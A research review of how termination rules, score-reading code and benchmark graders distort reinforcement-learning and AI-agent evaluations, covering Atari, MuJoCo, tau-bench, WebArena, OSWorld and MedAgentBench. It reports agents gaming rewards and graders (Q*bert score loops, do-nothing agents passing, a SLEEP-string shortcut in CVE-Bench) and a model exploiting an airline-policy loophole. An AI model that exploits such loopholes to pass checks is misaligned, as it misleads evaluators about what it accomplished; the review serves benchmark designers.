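Getting zero reward after an episode ends can distort training even when the agent doesn't use the benchmark's reward. In imitation learning, the agent learns to imitate recordings of an expert. A popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action in a particular state came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D.

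Researchers have mainly computed this reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the sign matters as much as what the discriminator has learned. If an untrained discriminator always outputs 0.5, the first formula gives 0.69 a step, which is a survival bonus worth 69 in discounted value. The second gives −0.69 a step, so the agent can avoid a loss of 69 by ending the episode immediately.

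In a test on Hopper, the discriminator was fixed at 0.5, so the first formula gave the agent a constant positive reward and no information from the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than that of behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly on the expert's actions. Hopper's episodes end when the robot topples, so the agent can collect more of any constant positive reward by staying up, and the benchmark's own reward includes a bonus for doing so. A researcher who tested GAIL only on robots like this one could mistake the effect of the ending rule for successful imitation.

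The same formula fails when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two moves. Another agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The step from start to middle makes up half of both agents' moves, so the best discriminator assigns it D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.69. The final step is half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the other agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back gets about zero because the expert never takes it. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms, which shrink all the rewards by the same factor.)

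At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route returns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour returns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44, so the agent gets more reward by turning back. The direct route would return more only if the first step's reward were less than about 2% of the last step's.

Their repair is to let the discriminator judge the ending too. They add the absorbing state to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, marked by an extra number in the observation, and learn a reward for it like any other. A terminating step is then worth

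r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ)

instead of r(last step) alone. With the untrained discriminator, the absorbing state also earns 0.69 a step, so ending the episode brings neither a gain nor a loss. As training proceeds, an ending becomes attractive only if the expert's episodes end that way. In practice they let the algorithm learn this value step by step, because calculating it directly from the formula made training less stable.

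On simulated robot-arm tasks that reward speed, the always-positive formula without the repair failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the repaired method learned quickly. The repair also helped with a third reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so this reward is mostly negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues also report that their full method needs about a tenth as many interactions with the environment, but this improvement comes from a separate change that lets the method reuse old experience.

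Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) found a case that the repair does not cover (*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*). In some tasks an episode can end either in success, for example at a goal, or in failure, for example in lava. Both endings lead to the same absorbing state, so if the expert's episodes end in success, the learned reward for that state can make failure attractive too. In three small grid worlds of this kind, agents trained with either the repaired method or the always-negative reward settled on poor behaviour. In simpler worlds where an episode ended only at the goal, the always-negative reward solved the task even with an untrained discriminator, the mirror image of the Hopper result.

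Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, without a learned reward for the absorbing state, and it did best in their worlds with several endings. The evidence is limited, because they ran only three seeds per result and compared against their own reimplementation of the rival method. They also didn't test tasks that reward survival, where Kostrikov and colleagues had seen the same formula cause episodes to end early.

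### Hopper in two benchmarks

Benchmark designers can also disagree about whether a fall should end the episode. In Gym's Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls. In the DeepMind Control Suite's version, which uses the same MuJoCo simulator, the episode continues to the 1,000-step limit, and the robot earns nothing while it is on the ground. This version also has an extra joint, and its reward for each step is always between 0 and 1. These design differences don't make either version faulty.

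Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether conclusions about algorithms carry over between the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper. They compared SAC, which learns directly from experience, with MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment and train on its predictions. They ran each algorithm with 30 seeds on Gym's Hopper, a copy without forced termination, and DeepMind's Hopper.

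On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled but the other two earned no reward, so the ranking changed. On the copy without termination, MBPO did badly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as on the original. The ending rule was therefore only part of the reason, and ALM's failure on the DeepMind version must come from something else or from several causes together.

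The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, uses no reward and tries to learn skills that a discriminator can tell apart. In its original evaluation on Gym's Hopper, it learned a variety of moving skills. On the DeepMind version, Voelcker and colleagues found that the robot mostly moved into a fixed pose and stayed there. They attribute this to the lack of termination, since different poses are easy to tell apart and a robot on the ground can hold one indefinitely. This explanation is plausible, but they judged the skills by eye and the two robots also have different bodies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the termination rule.

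Barkley and Fridovich-Keil showed in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) that the problem extends beyond Hopper. MBPO matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks, but on six of 15 DeepMind tasks it never improved on a random policy. They too conclude that termination alone cannot explain the gap, partly because MBPO did fairly well on DeepMind's walking robot, whose episodes don't end after a fall either.

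Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced much of the failure to the scale of the reward. MBPO trains one model to predict both the next state and the reward. In the DeepMind task they examined most closely, a humanoid learning to stand, the state errors outweighed the reward errors, and the model learned to predict rewards near zero. Since 95% of each training batch came from the model, little of the agent's training data showed that standing earned reward. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the two predictions separately and had the model predict the next state directly instead of the change in state. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had failed, and it kept its strong results on Gym.

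Both exceptions were Hopper tasks. Removing the robot's touch sensors from the observation let the repaired MBPO match SAC at standing, but not at hopping.

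## Scores and game endings read from Atari games

Atari games already had a score, whereas the designers of the robot tasks wrote their reward formulas from scratch. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) counts the games' independent origin as an advantage because it keeps researchers' biases out of them. But the console only drew the score on a television screen, so someone had to write code for each game to find the score in memory.

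### From console memory to reward

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) uses an emulator to run games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with 128 bytes of memory. After each action, code written for that game reads the score from this memory, and the reward is the change in score since the previous step. The same code determines whether the game is over and how many lives the player has left.

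Gym Retro, a similar library for other consoles, keeps this information in short configuration files. Gym Retro's *Game Integration* gives the files for Airstriker. They list the memory addresses of the score, the lives and a game-over flag, and they end the episode when the flag is 1 and no lives are left. If one address or condition were wrong, the game would still run normally, but the agent would learn a different task.

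The programmer also has to know how the game stores numbers. Atari games commonly store a score as decimal digits, two to a byte. The byte for 10 is then 0001 0000, which a program expecting an ordinary binary number would read as 16. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* describe no error of this kind, although one entry from 2015, "Some game fixes", gives no details.

An error in the lives count mainly affects researchers who end training episodes when the agent loses a life. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal to end episodes, because ending them when a life is lost gives the agent game-specific information and has questionable benefit.

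### When the score counter rolls over

A three-byte score counter holds six decimal digits, so it goes back to zero after 999,999. If a player with 999,950 points earns another 100, the counter shows 50, and the reward is 50 − 999,950 = −999,900 instead of 100.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found this fault in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. When they trained Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to deep Q-learning, its Asterix scores climbed to a million and then fell to random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. They noted the same pattern in the Asterix scores from the original Rainbow paper and the paper on Ape-X, a related algorithm.

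When a game's score counter rolls over at a million, the reported score is the true total minus a million for every rollover. An agent that earns 2.1 million points is given a score of 100,000 and ranks below one that earns 900,000. If good agents pass the million mark many times, their final scores are spread over the whole range and average close to 500,000, however skilled the agents are. Toromanoff and colleagues did not recalculate the published scores, so the size of the error in those papers is unknown.

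The fault probably did much less harm to training. As Castro explains, agents since the early deep Q-network (DQN) have usually clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. With clipping, losing a million points gives the agent a reward of −1, no worse than any other penalty, so it can keep playing well even after its reported score becomes meaningless.

Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 89,218,328 for Video Pinball. If the rollover keeps an agent's score from ever passing a million, the agent can cover at most 1.1% of the distance from random play to that record.

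The score counters roll over in the games themselves. In Gravitar, the highest score before this happens is 999,950, according to the Atari Compendium, a reference site for collectors. The player has not lost a million points when the counter rolls over, so the bug is in code that treats the counter as the score. The fix can be simple, because none of the 61 games that Toromanoff and colleagues tested has a genuine reward below −1,000. They recommend detecting and ignoring any larger loss. Adding a million to the reward instead would keep the points earned on that step.

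### Endings that the code missed

The release notes list fixes to the game endings in Q\*bert and Chopper Command and to the lives count in Gravitar. They include no scores from before or after the fixes, and only the Gravitar entry gives a cause, a "switch fall-through", which is a common mistake in C++. A switch statement jumps to the code for one case, but if the programmer forgets to mark where that code ends, the program continues into the next case and can overwrite the right answer.

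In Pitfall, the player collects treasure in a jungle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pitfall* page, the game ends when the player finds all the treasure, dies or runs out of time after 20 minutes. But the GitHub user Sebastian-Griesbach reported in *Pitfall does not terminate after timer runs out* that the episode continues after the time is up, even though the player can no longer move.

Sebastian-Griesbach's *Adding timeout termination to PitFall* (2026) proposes a fix for a bug that keeps an episode from ending when the player runs out of time with lives left. The existing code ends the episode if the lives byte is zero and a second byte, which controls a scrolling company logo, is not. It checks the second byte because the lives byte can briefly be zero while the player is dying. The logo scrolls before the first move, after the last death and when time runs out, so a timeout with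 lives left meets only the logo condition. The fix reads the minutes and seconds from memory and also ends the episode when both are zero.

This fault wastes training data but does not change the score, since a player who can't move earns nothing. The game's clock runs out after 18,000 steps, but researchers usually cut episodes off after 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes. An agent that survives until the clock runs out therefore spends the last third of its episode frozen. The learning algorithm also receives a truncation signal when it should receive a termination signal.

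An ALE maintainer asked whether users could switch the new ending off. Sebastian-Griesbach tried to offer the old ending as a game mode, but the change failed the project's tests. Sebastian-Griesbach then suggested dropping the option, arguing that the only reason to keep the old ending would be to compare with old results, and that anyone doing that should install the old version anyway.

### Time limits and the Atlantis score

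In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Machado and colleagues allowed 5 minutes of play and most later papers allowed 30, which multiplies such a score by about six. Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect by evaluating Rainbow and their extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under different time limits. The table gives the median score over 58 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

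| Time limit | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% |

Rainbow-IQN is ahead of Rainbow in every row. But its 5-minute result ties with Rainbow's 30-minute result, and its 30-minute result is slightly below Rainbow's unlimited one. These gaps are small. Most games had only one training run per algorithm, and on the 14 games with five runs, the median's standard deviation across runs was about 0.2 percentage points.

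A time limit can also hide real differences between agents. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, the published scores of Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN are almost identical. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, which all three agents reach. For Video Pinball, their supplement suggests a second explanation, since score rollovers would also push the averages of good agents together.

The paper that introduced the PPO algorithm reported the highest published score on Atlantis, 2,311,815. Toromanoff and colleagues call this score "almost certainly wrong" because it seems impossible to earn so many points in 30 minutes. It would take about 1,280 points a second. They add that the paper on C51, a component of Rainbow, made the same mistake and that an erratum followed. They don't give a corrected score for either paper. The agents may well have earned these points in longer episodes, in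 which case the reward code was right and the error was in comparing the scores with 30-minute results.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the time limit on games, or in practice raising it to 100 hours. Without the limit, Rainbow-IQN could play Asteroids indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow could not do so in any of its five.

### Games that never end

Removing the time limit on episodes exposed another fault. BattleZone regularly got stuck, and Yar's Revenge occasionally did. Once a game was stuck, even 20 hours of random actions produced no reward and did not end the episode. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the emulator, which they found by chance, and they suspect that it affects other games too. A single stuck episode was enough to ruin a training run. With a 30-minute limit, the same episode would have ended with whatever score the agent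 had, giving researchers no reason to look for a bug.

They fix this by ending an episode after five minutes without any reward. This handles a stuck emulator without limiting agents that are still scoring. It might also cut off an agent exploring a game with very rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but they don't test this separately.

The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists eight games that don't start until the player presses a button or moves the joystick. In six of them, the player must do so again after losing a life. Until then, the screen is frozen, the reward is zero and the episode doesn't terminate. Toromanoff and colleagues say this is "definitely not a bug", since a general agent should learn to start a game.

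In Tennis, an agent may score better by never starting the match. Toromanoff and colleagues note that random exploration loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn not to serve. The reward code correctly reports a score of 0 for a match that never begins, while random play scores −23.92 and the human baseline in most Atari papers is −8.3. Those papers usually convert scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%. On that scale, an agent that never serves gets 23.92 ÷ 15.62 = 153%, apparently well above human level.

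Pitfall has a similar problem. Random play scores −265 because hazards subtract points, so an agent that does nothing scores higher, at 0. Sebastian-Griesbach's repair would not end that agent's episode either, because the game's clock starts only when the player first moves.

### Points from a fault in the game

The game's own points were genuine in all these cases, but *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports an exception in Q\*bert. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour to complete a level.

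Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agents with an evolution strategy, which does not use the reward of individual steps. In each round, the program made 798 copies of a neural network with random changes to the weights, let each copy play one episode, and averaged the 50 with the highest scores to form the next network. One of three training runs on Q\*bert produced an agent that finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before the 25,000-step limit.

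Chrabaszcz and colleagues called this an in-game bug but could not explain it. The ALE read the score correctly, so no change to the subtraction would have removed the points. Only someone who watched the agent play could tell that the points were unrelated to completing levels.

The agent could not repeat the trick reliably, and it got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs with the same network. The reported mean is 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight episodes at 960,000 and 22 at 10,000 would give about the same figures, so there may have been no episode that scored near the mean. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so most of the method's apparent advantage on this game came from eight episodes.

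The 30 runs differed only in how long Chrabaszcz and colleagues made the agent wait before its first move, which was up to 30 steps. The game is deterministic and the network always chose the action with the highest output, so this short delay was apparently enough to decide whether the trick worked. The trick would probably be even harder to pull off in the setting that Machado and colleagues recommend, where the emulator repeats the previous action 25% of the time, but none of these papers tested this.

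Another Q\*bert agent from the same study exploited a loop that did not depend on a bug. When an enemy was close behind, the agent jumped off the pyramid and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could keep repeating the jump. Toromanoff and colleagues saw Rainbow-IQN settle into similar loops in games such as Bank Heist, where it kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out. In these cases the games and the reward code worked as intended, so any fault lies in treating the score as a measure of good play.

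The circling boat in CoastRunners belongs with these loops because the game's score was also read correctly. OpenAI ran the game through a different platform, called Universe. OpenAI's proposed remedies therefore add human demonstrations, human feedback or experience from other racing games to what the agent learns from, and leave the score counter unchanged.

Reward clipping, which researchers apply in their training code, can make the agent's goal differ from the score even when the native reward function is correct. In Bowling, a perfect series of strikes brings a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, because many small rewards were worth more after clipping than one large one.

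### Repairs up to version 0.12.0

The newest ALE release in the Farama Foundation's notes is version 0.12.0, from May 2026. It includes the fixes for Q\*bert, Gravitar and Chopper Command, but the notes list no fixes for the other faults.

| Game | Fault | Evidence of an effect on scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Wrong endings | No measurement | 0.6.0, December 2017 |
| Gravitar | Wrong lives count | No measurement | 0.6.1, November 2019 |
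| Chopper Command | Wrong game-over signal | No measurement | 0.7.4, February 2022 |
| Asterix, Video Pinball, Defender | Rollover counted as a loss | A million points lost per rollover, but no corrected scores | None listed |
| Pitfall | No ending when time runs out | None expected for the same play; effect on training unmeasured | Proposed in February 2026, not listed |
| BattleZone, Yar's Revenge | Emulator gets stuck | Ruined training runs, but no score comparison | None listed |
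| Q\*bert | Points from a game bug | Close to a million points in some episodes | None listed |

The score rollover in Asterix has been public for years. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/atari-py issues and pull requests*, an index of the package Gym users once used to run Atari games, lists a closed report about reaching the game's maximum score, opened by the user marintoro. It also lists a proposed fix for score wrapping in another game, Kaboom.

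Version 0.11.0 of the Arcade Learning Environment, released in April 2025, added a faster way to run many games at once, with an option to end episodes when the agent loses a life. The option had no effect until version 0.11.1 fixed it a month later. Anyone who used it in between trained on episodes that ended only when the game was over, possibly without knowing it.

Readers cannot tell from the environment name in a paper which of these repairs its agents had. ALE/ChopperCommand-v5 kept its name when version 0.7.4 repaired the game's ending and changed some of the v5 default settings. The installed version also depends on the surrounding software. EnvPool's *Atari* page lists ALE 0.7.5 as the basis for its games, which has all three repairs but predates version 0.8.0, the first to let a program check through the ALE whether an episode had terminated or been truncated.

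## Success checks in web, desktop and tool-use benchmarks

Unlike Atari games, tasks such as changing a flight booking, editing a spreadsheet or looking up an order have no built-in score for a benchmark to read, so designers have to write a success criterion for each one. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, uses 134 different functions to check whether the agent succeeded.

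Researchers have also examined the graders of two other benchmarks, WebArena and tau-bench. WebArena gives an agent copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. In tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It follows a written policy, uses tools that read and change a database, and talks to a language model that plays the customer.

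### Four kinds of check

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a reference text. If the two must match exactly, the grader rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Many tasks therefore only require the answer to contain the reference. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, counts 176 such tasks in WebArena and 45 that need an exact match. The looser rule accepts a response that lists every possible answer. It can also accept the opposite of the right answer, such as "not refundable" when the reference is "refundable".

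A second kind of check compares the final state of a database or file, rather than the agent's written answer, with the state that the reference solution produces. This gives a false fail when a task has several acceptable end states. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes an OSWorld task that asked the agent to join two CSV files but didn't mention their header rows, so an agent could reasonably keep or drop the second header. False passes occur when the correct end state is the same as the starting state, or when the grader checks only the fields that the task mentions and misses unwanted changes elsewhere. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests whether graders miss such changes by adding one to a correct run, for example by filling in an extra field.

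A third kind of check uses a script to inspect a web address, a page element or an application setting. The research group Epoch AI found that some OSWorld scripts were too lax and others too strict. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an unreadable 10% passes. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a pickup time of 12 p.m., which the user never mentioned. Scripts can also stop working when a website changes. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* shows one that looks for a page element labelled "search-date". The website had removed that label, so the script rejected correct searches.

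The fourth kind of check uses a language model as the judge. A judge can recognise a right answer that is worded differently from the reference, but it makes mistakes that a simple comparison would not. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted it.

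*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert reviews of 1,302 web-agent runs from five benchmarks, and no judge did best on all five. Rule-based checks tended to undercount successes, so replacing a judge with rules can reduce false passes but add false failures.

### A checklist of 43 items

The MIT example comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, in which Yuxuan Zhu, Daniel Kang and colleagues compiled a checklist for benchmark designers. They began with 78 benchmarks that eight AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 and narrowed these to 17 that test agents. The checklist items come from good practice in those benchmarks, published reports of their faults, advice from fields such as software testing, and the team's experience.

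Ten of the 43 items concern task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A task fails this condition if it is impossible or has a shortcut. Twenty items concern outcome validity, or whether passing the check means the agent succeeded at the task, and the other 13 concern what the designers report.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. They found task validity problems in seven, outcome validity problems in seven, and reporting problems in all ten.

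The count of seven in ten appears to include any benchmark that misses even one item, so some of the individual cases are less serious than the figure suggests. MLE-bench, for example, misses only one task-validity item, because its prompt does not state the versions of tools such as Python. The main text and the detailed results are also inconsistent in places. The main text uses tau-bench as its chief example of poor task validity, but in the detailed results tau-bench passes every task-validity item and the same fault is counted under outcome validity. The main text also criticises WebArena for not validating its judge, while the detailed results credit WebArena with having done so.

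Zhu and colleagues estimate that lax string matching and the judge together raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the grader varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout, which raised the rate of apparently correct programs by 31 points.

Another large error turned up during a revision of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker slips a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the data from the delay. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command without checking that the database had executed it. An agent could pass by adding the word anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5%. A second check passed agents that had contacted a forbidden server, but agents could reach this server directly without attacking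 the application. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%.

OSWorld's largest measured error made scores too low. Changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. That figure is probably an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46 and UI-TARS would have had to solve every broken task to gain that much. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones could lower a score by at most 3.5 percentage points.

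### Credit for doing nothing

In some tau-bench tasks, a customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the grader requires no particular words in the reply, so an agent that returns nothing also passes.

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. A few other tasks require the reply to contain a short text such as "4". An agent that printed the whole database passed these too, and scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

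The do-nothing agent compares even better with ordinary agents on tau-bench's reliability measure, pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k attempts. An ordinary agent's score falls as k rises, because it sometimes fails a task it solved before. The do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

Not every tau-bench airline score is 38 points too high, because an agent that checks the ticket and correctly refuses deserves its pass. But the grader also passes agents that get stuck, stop early or refuse for the wrong reason, because they too leave the database unchanged. An agent that wrongly issues a refund fails, so a weak agent that often gives up can outrank a better one that sometimes makes a wrong change.

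WebArena and OSWorld have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Some WebArena tasks have no answer, and the expected reply is "N/A". The judge also accepts an empty reply to these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. OSWorld includes 30 tasks that its designers considered impossible and that the agent is supposed to report as such. An agent that called every task impossible would presumably score about 8%.

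The problem carried over to tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. *Veritas* (2026) identified 24 airline tasks on which the grader scores doing nothing the same as a correct run. On 33 other tasks, the grader rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, a run with a small error. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses per task in this group.

### A write that never happened

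A check of the final state assumes that the agent's tools work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested that assumption for 34 tools from four benchmarks, all of which are supposed to change data.

The researchers first wrote a contract for each tool, listing what it should do according to the text the agent can read. The documentation of one tau2-bench tool, for example, says that a phone line must be active before the tool adds mobile data to it. A program then called the tool in a fresh environment, once with an active line and once with a suspended one, and compared the data before and after. Finally, the researchers traced which tasks' graders read the affected data. The program did not work with MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark with simulated patient records, so they read that benchmark's code by hand.

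They confirmed seven defects in tools:

| Benchmark | Tool | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Write to a patient's record | Reports success but writes nothing |
| tau2-bench | Add mobile data | Also adds data to suspended lines, and bills for it |
| tau2-bench | Cancel a flight reservation | Does not free the seats |
| AgentDojo | Update a scheduled payment | Cannot turn off "recurring", but reports success |
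| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | Drops the end time from the booking but repeats it in the confirmation |
| AgentDojo | Invite someone to Slack | Never sends the invitation email |
| MM-ToolSandbox | List payment-app activity | Ignores the requested sort order |

Some of these are ordinary programming mistakes. The payment tool changes the "recurring" setting only if the new value counts as true in Python, so it ignores a request to stop a recurring payment by setting the value to False. In the mobile-data tool, someone had commented out the check for an active line.

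The eighth confirmed fault is in MedAgentBench's grader. When an agent sends a write request, the benchmark checks the format and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but it never changes the record. The grader looks for that message in the transcript and compares the request's contents with the expected contents. Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks require a write, and the grader doesn't read the record back in any of them.

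The MedAgentBench paper describes this shortcut, but the agent gets no warning of it. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0 to 71.33% across 12 models, show how often a model sent the expected request. These rates are still useful, since a correct request would probably work on a real system. They are less informative about an agent that checks its own work, because such an agent would read the record, find it unchanged and perhaps send the request again.

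Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 1,135 of the 2,285 graders in tau2-bench's telecom tasks read data that the missing phone-line check could affect, but none of the reference solutions adds data to a suspended line. To test the graders, they edited 1,120 reference solutions so that the agent suspended the line, added the data and then reactivated it. The graders passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 with the repaired one. They would therefore reward a breach of the documented rule, but the experiment does not show that any real agent has benefited.

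We also can't tell from the audit how common such defects are in general, because the team chose some of the tools for defects they already knew about. AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which they went on to cover every tool that changes data, and at least 5 of those 25 tools did not match their descriptions. The true number could be higher, because when the team planted faults in real tools, the program found only 11 of the 44 it could score. In most of the missed cases, the contract covered the fault but none of the test calls triggered it.

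In September 2026 they reported their findings to the maintainers of three of the benchmarks. The fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, does not accept outside reports.

### Correct work that graders reject

False fails are easy to overlook because a rejected run looks like an agent's mistake. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

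In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task. In another seven (4.7%), the task was broken, including one where the agent had to get the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures reviewed | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
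| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena run, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the string match rejected the answer. WorkArena, where agents fill in forms in business software, had no false fails in the sample. Its grader checks specific records and fields, which leaves less room for differences in wording.

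The samples are too small to give a reliable rate for each benchmark. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer. Without screenshots, one of the language models found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10, so an audit that relies on text logs may miss many false fails.

The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so the false-fail rate n it implies, which is a share of right results, depends on the agent's measured score. If the figure applied to an agent with a measured score of 20%, and the grader never accepted a wrong result, then 10.7% of the agent's recorded failures, or 8.6% of all tasks, would be right results that the grader rejected. The agent's true score would be 28.6%, and n would be 30%. For an agent with a measured score of 60%, the true score would be 64.3% and n would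 be 7%.

The grader's mistakes will probably make up a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve, because stronger agents make fewer real mistakes. Stronger agents may also find solutions that the designers did not consider. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, gives the example of a task to change the background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had classed the task as impossible because the editor's own settings were not enough, but agents did it by installing an extension. The grader passed only agents that reported the task as impossible, so it failed the ones that completed it.

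A similar case on tau2-bench is harder to judge. The airline's policy barred changes to basic economy flights, but it let passengers change cabin and allowed flight changes in the other cabins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flight. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal, so the grader recorded a failure, though it would presumably have passed an agent that did nothing.

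Anthropic covered this under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks" in the model's system card, but called it "creative problem solving" in a blog post quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. The written policy permitted each step, though a real airline might well have wanted to prevent the result. When Anthropic made that intention explicit in the policy, the model stopped using the workaround.

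*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), in its review of tau-bench failures, faults an agent that clearly breaks an explicit requirement of the policy but gives it the benefit of the doubt where the policy is ambiguous. By that rule, this was probably a false fail.

### What the corrected releases changed

*WebArena Verified* reports a review of all 812 WebArena tasks. The new release replaces substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of data, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. Agents must also return answers in a fixed format. An agent that could not complete a task must state why instead of writing "N/A". This should stop empty replies from passing.

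ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a false pass that the release removes. The old grader checked only which page the agent opened, so it passed agents that opened the right page but never retrieved the data. The new grader also requires the agent to report that it retrieved something, which could produce a false fail if an agent does the work but labels it incorrectly.

The review reduced false fails by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested. That is the clearest before-and-after figure for any of these corrections, but it doesn't show how much the agent's score changed or whether other agents would gain as much. The release's subset of hard tasks has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract and 258 according to the documentation, so a score on it is hard to interpret without a version number.

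Some teams have made their own corrections. *Surfer 2* changed 71 WebArena tasks, in one case correcting the expected number of orders from 24 to 21, and judged answers by a different method. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) publishes both the original and the corrected scores, which is safer for comparisons. However, it reviews only failed runs, so its corrections can only raise a score.

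OSWorld's designers spent over 400 hours checking the benchmark before its release in April 2024, but it needed far more work than they expected. Fifteen months later, about ten people spent roughly two months dealing with some 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders and kept the task instructions unchanged where possible. The graders now accept several ways of joining CSV files, and graders for many web tasks check the URL instead of the page layout.

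XLANG Lab reran agents on the corrected release, OSWorld-Verified, and the best scored 60.76%. The effect of the corrected graders is unknown, because the lab's announcement did not give old and new scores for the same agents, and the lab also moved the benchmark to different computing infrastructure when it corrected the graders.

Epoch AI found that OSWorld's maintainers had changed another 10% or so of the instructions after the July 2025 release, and that people still called the benchmark simply "OSWorld". About 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. In one, the reference answer for a median price was 24.93, while Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another 10% or so of the tasks relied on live websites and could break again.

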